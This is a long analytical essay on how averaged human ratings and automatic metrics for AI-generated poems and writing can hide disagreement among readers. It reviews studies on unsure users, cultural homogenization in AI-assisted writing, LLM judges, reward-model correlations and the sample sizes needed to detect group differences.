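Whether 70% is a sensible result depends on why the second half hesitated. They may be nearly indifferent, like Ruth. In the formula Gölz and colleagues use for readers' choices, if raters have a consistency (β) of 5, one who picks P 95% of the time gets 0.59 more utility from P than from Q, while one who picks Q 55% of the time gets only 0.04 more from Q. Favouring P then helps the first half of the panel much more than it hurts the second.

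Elsie's votes could look the same for a different reason. Suppose the second half of the panel like Q as much as the first half like P, with the same gap of 0.59, but are so unsure of themselves that their β is only 0.34. They would still choose Q 55% of the time. The two poems would have the same average utility, and P would win only because its supporters were more confident. If people like Elsie made up 60% of the panel, P would still win 65% of comparisons, even though most raters preferred Q and Q had the higher average utility.

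Collecting more votes wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the gap. A control pair, such as a poem and the same poem with its lines shuffled, could identify raters who choose unreliably in general, but it would miss Elsie, who doubts herself only about matters of taste. Researchers could learn more by asking raters how much they would mind getting the other poem, or by telling them that neither choice is the educated one and seeing whether their votes become more consistent.

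Doubt may also be more common in some groups. If people have learned from a hierarchy of taste that what they like is inferior, they may vote for it less firmly than others vote for what they like. Their taste would then count for less in pooled comparisons, even though everyone had the same number of votes and nobody meant to exclude them.

Karim's near-even votes are accurate today, but he may develop a clearer preference within a year. That hardly matters if the score is used to choose the poem he gets tomorrow, but it matters more if the score is used to train a chatbot he will use for years. Counting his later taste instead is also a problem, because that taste may depend on which poems the chatbot has been giving him.

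Tomas is at no disadvantage in a pairwise comparison, where he only has to choose, but he has less influence when a study asks raters to explain their choices. WritingPreferenceBench's entry test, for example, would probably have excluded him however consistent his choices were.

### What the system fills in

When these four people use the chatbot, it has to fill in whatever they leave out. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models when a system should guess such details and when it should ask. Each user has a list of yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but has a fixed probability of differing from their group on any given point. The system is given how common each taste is, asks about some points and guesses the rest. A user's score is the total number of preferences, minus one for every question and one for every wrong guess.

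Suppose a poem has ten such features, 90% of users belong to the majority group, and each user has a 10% chance of departing from their group's taste on each feature. If the system asks no questions, its best guess is the majority's taste on every feature, which gives an average score of 9 for majority users and 1 for minority users. Asking two questions would raise the minority's average to 6.0 but lower the majority's to 7.1, because most majority users would be answering questions they didn't need. The overall average would fall from 8.2 to 7.0, so a system that maximises the average asks nothing.

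Park and colleagues also tried this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system had to work out each person's top two. When the penalty for asking a question was 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the highest average score. Giving more weight to the users who did worst raised the best number of questions to nine, and eventually to all ten.

Asking helps only if users can answer. Tomas might manage if each question came with examples, but Karim would be guessing. In the ten-feature example, the system switches to the minority's taste if both answers point that way. Two random answers would both point that way a quarter of the time, and Karim would then get a poem tailored to a taste he doesn't have. Elsie might give the answers she thinks she ought to give.

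The default may not match the average reader's taste either. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied how models choose when several answers are reasonable, as when a user asks what to name a child. The models had strong preferences that persisted when the researchers repeated the test, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could alter them radically. Users with no idea what they want might well ask a model to list some options and then rank them, and the researchers found unexpected interactions between those two steps.

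Ruth can accept the default without losing anything. Karim has nothing to compare it with, so he may assume that's how wedding poems sound. Elsie may dislike it and conclude that the fault is hers. Tomas knows it's wrong but can't say what to change.

*From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) describes a problem like his among people creating 3D scenes with AI. Several weren't sure how to phrase their requests, and some worried about their English. The system often produced a coherent, detailed scene anyway. But it added so much on its own that users couldn't easily tell what effect their words had, so they had trouble learning to control it.

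### Writers in India and the United States

Experiments on AI-assisted writing compare people by nationality, first language, skill or confidence rather than sorting them into these four kinds. None of those traits is the same as being unsure what one wants, but the results still help show who accepts a default and what happens to their writing.

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: pieces about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words at a time. People could press a key to accept a suggestion or keep typing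 to dismiss it.

On average, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task, and Americans accepted 19%. The model's words made up 53% of the Indian participants' finished texts and 42% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Indian participants benefited less, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. Suggestions shortened the Indian participants' average writing time by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180, and the Americans' by 30%, from 232 to 161. The difference between these reductions wasn't statistically significant.

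Even the result per suggestion is hard to interpret, because it is a person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted, without first subtracting the speed they would have reached without AI. The Indian participants also wrote more slowly without AI, so their figure could be lower even if each suggestion helped them just as much.

The study also reports that Indian participants modified suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% compared with 59.4%), which would indicate that the suggestions fitted them less well. But the significance test treated 100 resamplings of the same data as 100 independent observations. Each percentage varied by 4 or 5 points from one resampling to the next, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

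The evidence for a change in style is better. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. With AI, Indian participants' writing moved closer to Americans' unaided writing than Americans' writing moved to Indians' unaided writing, though both shifts were small. A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart correctly classified 83% of the emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it. People writing to a boss about leave have little reason to mention national dishes or festivals, so the suggestions probably changed subtler habits of phrasing.

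People's stated favourites changed much less. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet only 5 of the 36 Indian participants who saw suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw none. Some who saw suggestions still chose Diwali but described it in more general terms. One participant without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one with suggestions wrote of family gatherings, joyous celebrations and a time of happiness and warmth.

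Perhaps people reject a default when they already know their answer and accept it when they have no firm view, which may often be the case with the wording of a sentence. That would fit the idea that defaults influence unsure users the most. But the experiment didn't measure how sure anyone was, and the Indian participants may have accepted more suggestions because most of them were writing in a second language.

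*Bridging or broadening Gaps*, a study from the University of California, Riverside, comes closer by measuring writing self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to write. In the study, 327 native and non-native English writers in the United States wrote a cover letter for an imaginary job. Each then received AI-written text in either simple or advanced vocabulary and could use as much of it as they liked when revising the letter. Non-native writers favoured the simple text, while native writers tended to use the advanced text.

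This difference was larger among people with low self-efficacy, whose choices depended more on their language background. If they had accepted whatever the AI offered, the two groups should have become more alike, with both using a lot of either text. Thinking that the AI's text was better than their own didn't explain the pattern.

People can also know exactly what they want, such as the correct spelling of their own name, and find that a default doesn't suit them. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People*, interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use AI writing tools. Many valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional, but also felt that the developers hadn't had Black users in mind. The tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, and participants found some of the corrections hurtful.

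### Confidence, copying and ownership

Using a chatbot may also make people less sure of themselves. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) followed 302 native English speakers as they wrote an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request, the writers rated from 1 to 7 their confidence that they could complete the essay alone and their trust in the model. Confidence fell by about 0.12 points per request, while trust rose by about 0.11. Writers made between four and five requests on average, which implies a typical fall in confidence of about half a point.

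Individual writers varied much more than this. Confidence ended at least two points lower for 83 of them, stayed fairly steady for 171, and fell but then recovered for 33. Those whose confidence fell used more of the model's wording and ideas than the steady writers did, and felt less like the author of the result.

All three groups started about equally confident, at around 6 out of 7, so the writers who lost confidence had not started with less of it. Doubt may have led them to copy, copying may have made them doubt themselves, or a difficult essay may have caused both. Because everyone had access to the model, the study can't show whether confidence would have fallen without it.

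Writers whose confidence fell also asked the model to edit their text more often than writers whose confidence held steady, and those who recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence stayed low. This suggests that somebody like Elsie might do better to ask the chatbot what is weak about her funny poem than to have it rewrite the poem, though confident people may simply be more willing to ask for criticism.

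Personalised help might solve the problem of a default that suits somebody else. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, tested one form of it with 46 people, who each read two newspaper articles with opposing views and wrote an essay on the topic. The AI based its suggestions only on passages the person had highlighted for 24 of them, and on the full articles for the other 22.

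In the personalised group, unedited AI text made up 92% of the average essay, compared with 71% in the other group. These writers also reported a lower sense of ownership (3.7 out of 7, against 4.8) and autonomy (4.4 against 5.4). They highlighted about three times as many passages, which Qin and colleagues interpret as collecting material for the AI rather than trying to understand the articles.

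This personalisation was narrow, since a highlight shows what someone considers important, not how they like to write. A system that had learned Elsie's taste in poems might affect her differently. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, so a developer who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the loss of ownership.

Satisfaction may also depend on what people expected. In an experiment by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each saw a page describing the model they were about to use. The description was accurate for a third of them, named a more advanced model for another third, and named a less advanced model for the rest.

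The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, not on how it was described. But people's impressions of the model changed according to whether it met their expectations and whether they grew more confident while using it, not according to the quality of their work. Participants who overestimated their model also submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording than those who underestimated it, with similarity scores of 0.32 and 0.17. Someone with no settled taste might rely even more on a chatbot's reputation, but the study didn't test this.

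Imprecise measurement partly explains why no link appeared between quality and impressions. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, which was as well as the human raters agreed with one another. Scores this imprecise would hide any relationship that wasn't strong. Morabito and colleagues also apply their finding to public leaderboards, but Arena's votes are blind, so reputation could influence them only if visitors recognised a model from its style.

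### When AI help raises confidence

However, some evidence suggests that AI assistance can make writers more confident in their writing ability. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, had 13 Korean undergraduates write two essays each. Those who could use ChatGPT for both ideas and text rated their writing self-efficacy at 82 out of 100 on average, compared with 62 for those who wrote without it.

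Only two students wrote without AI, however, and one of them was used to having it and gave very low ratings. The range of uncertainty included no difference. The pilot does suggest the type of help may matter. Self-efficacy fell between the first essay and the second for all five students who used AI only for their sentences, and rose by an average of 11 points for the two who used it only for ideas. Song and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which undergraduates who used AI writing platforms gained more confidence than those who used traditional digital storytelling tools.

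In a much larger study, *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write about things they were grateful for or write a letter to somebody they wanted to thank. Some saw suggested words as they typed, while others got questions to think about and wrote every word themselves. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in writing self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to write. This counts against a simple rule that suggesting words damages confidence and asking questions protects it. It doesn't show that AI leaves confidence unchanged, because everyone had some form of AI help.

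Among participants who saw suggested words, those who accepted more felt less ownership of the text but rated the experience more highly. Many participants said the AI helped when they were stuck. One rarely used the suggested text but found that it prompted new thoughts. Karim has few ideas about wedding poems, so a draft he rejects could be useful in the same way, by showing him something he doesn't want.

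In a 2024 experiment on short stories, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that AI-generated ideas improved the work of less creative writers most, according to people who read the stories. This counts against assuming that people with less ability always benefit less from AI. But the readers judged how good the stories were, not whether the writers had ended up with the stories they wanted. How well people write also doesn't determine whether they know what story they want to tell.

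### Separating doubt from indifference

Self-efficacy is the closest these studies come to measuring how unsure users are, but it concerns ability rather than taste. Elsie may be confident that she could write a good funny poem but unsure whether to read one at a wedding. The most direct evidence is that people who lose confidence while writing an essay tend to copy more and feel less ownership. None of the experiments tested whether the default served people without a settled preference worse than it served others.

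Researchers could do this with poems by asking people to choose between the same pairs twice, a week apart, and to say each time how sure they were and how much they would mind getting the other poem. People like Elsie would choose consistently but report little confidence. People like Ruth wouldn't mind getting either poem. Karim's choices would be inconsistent, but he might become more consistent after a few weeks of reading, which would distinguish him from somebody who was careless.

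Everyone would then ask a chatbot for a poem. Half would get a single draft, and the rest would choose from several contrasting ones. If Elsie kept a solemn draft when she saw nothing else but picked a funny one when she had the choice, the single draft would have kept her from getting the kind of poem she preferred. If Karim kept the solemn draft and still liked it a month later, it would be hard to tell whether it had suited him all along or he had learned to like what he was given.

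## What measurement can and cannot reveal

Because an average hides disagreement, it can't reveal on its own whether a metric harms anyone. Each harm needs its own measurement, and each measurement has a blind spot:

| Harm | What could show it | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's taste is outvoted | Separate scores for each group of readers | Ratings of the same texts by many people in each group, with their backgrounds | Groups nobody thought to name, and minorities within a group |
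| A style is marked down | The score gap between two versions of a text that differ only in style | Versions that people who use the style find natural, rated by readers who do and don't use it | Whether the style is part of what makes the text good |
| Everyone gets similar text | Similarity between outputs, compared with what people write | Many answers to each request from many models, plus human answers | Whether readers mind |
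| Unsure users are steered | Differences between people who get different defaults at random | Their preferences beforehand, and again weeks later | Whether a lasting change is learning or habit |

Disaggregated evaluation, which reports scores separately by group, needs far more ratings than most studies collect. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, used three raters per post. When two outvoted the third, nobody could tell whether the third had a different standard or had misread the post.

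### Twenty-five ratings per text

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected enough ratings to show how much readers' opinions varied. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and 58% of the requests asked for creative content. For each of 50 requests, they collected 15 AI responses and had 25 people rate each response's overall quality from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare the responses in each of ten pairs per request, giving 12,500 comparisons.

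The raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly from "much better" to "much worse". Jiang and colleagues then tested how well automatic scores matched the mean human rating. They used six reward models and two LLM judges, each with two sets of instructions. They also scored the responses by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, using 56 models and counting lower perplexity as better.

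The next table shows the average correlations, where 1 means two scores rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. It ranks responses by entropy, which is highest when raters spread their marks evenly over the scale.

| Automatic score | All 750 responses | 120 most contested | 60 most contested | 30 most contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
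| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well when people's preferences differ, and also when responses are similar in quality. They say both results hold however they select the responses.

When disagreement was measured by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation was 0.38 for the 30 most contested responses, slightly higher than for the full set. The subsets are small, and a correlation near zero from 30 responses has a margin of error of about 0.36 either way.

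### Contested texts in the middle of the scale

Part of the drop may be a statistical effect unrelated to how well the models judge. A response with a mean of 4.8 must have received mostly 5s, so its raters can't have disagreed much. When raters spread their marks evenly from 1 to 5, the mean is 3. Choosing the most contested responses therefore tends to select ones with means near the middle of the scale.

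A metric's correlation with mean ratings tends to be lower when the means span a narrow range. A metric may reliably separate poems that average 2 from poems that average 4, yet correlate only weakly with the means on a set where every poem averages between 2.8 and 3.2. If the correlation over the full range is r, and the means in a subset have u times the original spread, the expected correlation in the subset is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). Halving the spread would lower the reward models' correlation from 0.33 to 0.17, even if the models were just as accurate as before.

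Mean ratings are also less precise when readers disagree more. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean of 25 has a typical error of 0.16, but with a standard deviation of 1.4 the typical error is 0.28. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains that no metric's correlation with a set of ratings can be expected to exceed the square root of their reliability. The five Persian readers' creativity scores have a reliability of 0.489, so that limit is 0.70, even for a metric that perfectly predicted what Persian readers in general thought.

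The effect of range is easiest to check in the results for responses of similar quality. To select these, Jiang and colleagues removed responses with unusually high or low mean ratings, which directly narrows the range. Their strictest cut left 598 of the 750. If the means followed a bell curve, that cut would reduce their spread to about 69% of the original. The last column applies the formula with that figure:

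| Automatic score | All 750 responses | 598 similar responses | Expected from the narrower range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B | 0.364 | 0.266 | 0.260 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.337 |
| Average of six reward models | 0.330 | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4o as judge of overall quality | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.315 |

The narrower range would explain at least three-quarters of each drop, and all of it in two cases. This calculation is rough because it assumes a bell curve and a straight-line relation between the scores and the ratings.

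Another result from Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They selected the 40% of responses closest in quality within each request, which leaves the differences between requests in place. In one version of this test, the reward models' correlation fell only to 0.30. When they used the same method to select the closest 40% from the whole pool, it fell to 0.10. If the reward models did poorly because the responses were similar in quality, both selections should have caused a large drop.

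Jiang and colleagues report no correction for restricted range. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticise other parts of the study but don't examine the ratings. Researchers in other fields do warn about the problem. For example, *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its correlations are weaker within bands of similar scores because the range is restricted.

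Models may still be worse at judging contested texts, and Infinity-Chat has enough ratings for a better test. Researchers could randomly divide each response's 25 raters, using nine to identify the contested responses and the other 16 as two panels of eight. If the correlation between the two panels fell as much on the contested responses as the models' correlations did, the drop would be little evidence that models are worse at judging them.

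### People as a control

Comparing a model with people seems an obvious way to make the test fair, but it can mislead in the opposite direction. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, examined tasks where several people had labelled each item. In one, people and the model Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

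| Items | Among the people | Between their majority and the model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to match the majority about as well as people match one another. It looks much better than people on items they disagreed about and worse on items they all agreed on. Elangovan and colleagues show by simulation that even random labels can look better than people when people disagree about enough items. If two people disagree about an item, a third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

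Sorting the items by how much people agreed exaggerates the contrast, because people's agreement is then 1.00 by definition on unanimous items and has to be low on divided ones. A reader who saw only the model's column would conclude, as Jiang and colleagues did, that disagreement makes the model worse, but after seeing both columns might conclude that the model does better than people on divided items.

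Researchers can set one person's labels aside and use the others' labels to decide which items are contested. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this for text classification. In its more reliable datasets, 13 models' average agreement with the person set aside fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the texts or the instructions. For poems, disagreement could also come from taste.

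Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. For matters of opinion, they also propose comparing the whole distribution of people's ratings with the model's. The evaluator groups texts by median human rating, then measures how much the two distributions differ within each group. The result, called binned Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

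Comparing how often a model and people give each rating can reveal patterns that a correlation does not show. When the model Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of summaries, its agreement with people was 0.49. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although people's median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. But a model could score well on this comparison by giving the right mix of 1s and 5s to the wrong poems. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend using the comparison alongside measures of agreement on individual items.

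### A judge that gave AI stories full marks

If a metric gives every text the same score, its correlation with human ratings is undefined, because the metric's scores don't vary. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found an LLM judge that did this. They collected 100 stories by people on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who had written the stories, 115 readers and Llama 3.3 70B rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities.

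The judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of the 11 qualities: effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and overall creativity, so it couldn't have ranked the five models on any of these. It also scored the AI stories significantly above the human ones on all 11 qualities, whereas the readers did so only on authenticity and elaboration.

Statistical significance makes the judge's preference for AI stories look more uniform than it is. On overall creativity, the judge rated the AI stories 0.10 points higher than the human ones and readers rated them 0.11 higher, but only the judge's gap was significant, because its scores varied so little. Its preference is clearer for novelty, where it rated the AI stories 0.70 higher and readers rated them 0.15 higher. The maximum score of 5 may also have hidden a larger preference on creativity, since the judge gave the human stories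 an average of 4.90.

Among the human stories, the judge's ranking was weakly related to the readers' for elaboration (0.31) and not at all for surprise (0.01). But each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, so even a perfect judge could not have matched them closely. The human and AI stories were also written for different prompts. And 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read machine translations. Translation by a model may have made the human stories read more like the AI ones.

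Tutone and colleagues call Llama's behaviour as a judge self-preference, though it had written none of the stories. It may favour the style that models share, or simply polished writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) presents a statistical method for measuring a judge's bias towards its own output and that of related models. A judge with either kind of bias could mark down a human writer's style. If developers train new models on its scores, the bias could also make their outputs more alike.

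### Similarity between outputs

Researchers usually measure similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. Jiang and colleagues sent each of 100 requests to 25 models, 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

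Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests as their baseline, and these typically have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. They compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs from the same model were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models' answers were therefore still unusually alike, but much less so than the comparison with the 0.11 baseline suggested.

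Counting ideas gives a more concrete result. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 responses from the original study and 80.5% of 750 responses from newer models. Jiang and colleagues had described a second cluster of metaphors about weaving, but weaving appeared in only 3% of the 2,150 original responses.

The two measures can also give conflicting results on whether variety has improved. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The spread of the embeddings rose sharply, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The new metaphors may have differed more in their wording than in their ideas.

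Nobody yet knows how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people might also choose that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from people but discarded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Similarity isn't always harmful, since a hundred couples could each be delighted with much the same wedding poem. The harm is easier to see when some people want something else. Researchers could let half of a group choose from ten typical AI poems and the other half from ten deliberately varied ones, then compare the least satisfied readers in each half. The comparison would show whether sameness leaves some readers without a poem they like, but it wouldn't measure what a culture loses when everyone's poems sound alike.

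### How many readers a comparison needs

Say an evaluator suspects that readers over 60 rate a particular poem half a point lower than younger readers do. The required number of readers per group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

where SD is the standard deviation of ratings within a group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With a standard deviation of 1.2 and a gap of 0.5, the answer is about 90 readers per group, or 180 in all. Detecting a gap of a quarter of a point would take four times as many.

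Even Infinity-Chat has too few raters per response to reliably detect differences between groups of raters on a single response. If a response's 25 raters were split into groups of 12 and 13, the groups' average ratings would have to differ by about 1.3 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Black raters made up about 14% of those who gave their background, so a typical response had three or four Black raters. Their average would have to differ from the other raters' by about two points for the same chance of detection.

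Rating more texts helps, but only up to a point. Suppose the question is whether older readers give lower ratings to free verse in general. Each reader's average over many poems is steadier than a single rating, but a reader who is severe or dislikes free verse will score low on all of them. If a quarter of the variance in ratings comes from such lasting differences between readers, the numbers are:

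| Poems rated by each reader | Readers per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 36 | 180 |
| 10 | 29 | 290 |
| 100 | 23 | 2,300 |

Even with unlimited poems, each group would need about 23 readers. If five people rate 100 poems each, the study has 500 ratings but only five readers. These figures apply only to the poems in the study, and generalising to free verse as a whole also requires enough different poems.

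Infinity-Chat is more useful when all its texts are pooled. About 300 of its 2,296 raters identified as Black, enough to look for average differences between them and other raters across the whole set. But its 31,250 judgements average about 14 per person, probably too few to learn an individual's taste.

An evaluator who tests many groups should expect false alarms. With 20 comparisons and no real differences, a 5% threshold produces one false alarm on average. The evaluator can also group readers by taste instead of age or background, but should use half of the ratings to form the groups and the other half to test them. Groups formed and tested on the same ratings will differ even if the ratings are random.

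To find out whether a metric marks down a style, an evaluator has to compare the metric's scores with readers' ratings. Suppose a metric scores the dialect version of a poem half a point below the mainstream version. If speakers of the dialect rate the two versions equally and other readers rate the dialect version half a point lower, the metric has reproduced the other readers' preference. If both groups prefer the mainstream version, the dialect version may just be a bad translation. An evaluator needs a panel of each kind of reader to distinguish these cases, and the calculation above applies to both panels.

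### Checking a metric against the average

Suppose the poetry app's 80 rhyme lovers give every rhymed poem an 8 and every free-verse poem a 4, while the other 20 readers give rhymed poems a 2 and free-verse poems a 9. The means are 6.8 for rhymed poems and 5.0 for free verse. A metric that reproduces these means has a correlation of 1 with the average rating. Its correlation with the minority's ratings is −1, because it ranks every free-verse poem below every rhymed one.

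The usual check on a metric is whether it agrees with average human ratings, which makes the check circular when someone complains that the metric favours majority taste. A developer who answers that the metric agrees almost perfectly with human ratings is relying on the same average that the complaint is about. A metric that served the minority better would score worse on this check.

The average can also hide how poorly a judge matches individuals when there is no clear minority. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only about 0.16. This gap overstates the judge's advantage over a typical expert, because a mean of 16 is much less noisy than one person's scores. By the standard formulas, a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34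 with the mean of the other 15, and the judge would correlate at only about 0.33 with a typical expert.

Adding more judges doesn't expose an error that they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that such an error changes the judges' average without causing any disagreement. Low disagreement therefore shows that the judges are consistent but not that they are right. For example, ten LLM judges trained on the same pooled preferences could all undervalue free verse.

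A high correlation between a metric and readers' ratings also doesn't show what will happen when developers train a system to raise the metric. A metric might score competent poems above incoherent ones but, among the competent poems, give higher scores to those with more clichés. Its correlation over all poems could still be high, yet training would eventually make the system's poems more clichéd.

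*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) gives a method for predicting the gain in human-rated quality from selecting texts by a metric, using texts with several ratings each. The method approximates the gain as A√d + Bd, where d measures how far selection has moved the mix of texts from where it started. A is positive if the metric and the ratings rise together. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off. On held-out summaries, translations and stories, using both terms predicted the gain better than using A alone. The formula only covers mild selection, and in a small training experiment the actual gain was about half of what ideal selection would have achieved.

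But human-rated quality here is still the average of other raters' scores, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. In the poetry app, the method would correctly predict that sending more rhyme raises the average rating, even as readers who prefer free verse became less satisfied. Very large datasets have the same limitation if they record only pooled choices. Spangher and colleagues, for example, combine personal preference and noise in a single term of their model.

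Testing a metric built from average ratings requires evidence that doesn't come from the same average. An evaluator can report the metric's correlation with each group's ratings separately, using raters who had no part in building it. They can also check whether readers keep a poem, return to it or ask for another like it. These measures have their own biases, since people may keep a poem because it is short, but using them doesn't require assuming that everyone shares the majority's preference.

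### What no rating records

All these methods depend on who gave the ratings. Infinity-Chat's raters had English as their first language, at least a high-school diploma, and a record of at least 100 tasks on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. The people who set their earlier tasks had approved at least 99% of their work. These rules help exclude careless raters, but they also exclude people who never do such work, and perhaps some whose honest answers looked wrong to the person who set the task. Weighting can give a group more influence only if the group has at least one rater.

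Language models are a poor substitute for readers missing from a study. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested language models as respondents to two workplace questionnaires. The typical model's answers varied about half as much as people's. If simulated poetry readers behaved the same way, they would understate the disagreement that a study of taste is meant to measure.

Ratings also can't show what readers would have thought of texts that the systems didn't produce. If nearly every metaphor readers see describes time as a river, they can only compare versions of that metaphor. If training has made a chatbot stop writing free verse, its ratings could stay high and its raters could agree with one another because the poems that would have divided them never appear. Evaluators can partly correct for this by adding human poems and deliberately unusual AI ones to the set, but they first have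 to identify what is missing.

What people read can change what they like. If ratings of AI poems rise over five years, the poems may have improved or readers may have grown used to the style. Having new readers rate the same old poems every year would help separate these explanations. If the old poems' ratings also rose, readers' standards probably changed, though a different mix of readers could have the same effect. Linking the change to AI writing would require comparing these readers with similar ones who had seen little of it, and such readers may be hard to find once AI writing is common. Even then, the ratings couldn't show whether readers had learned to appreciate something good in the style or had forgotten what they used to like.
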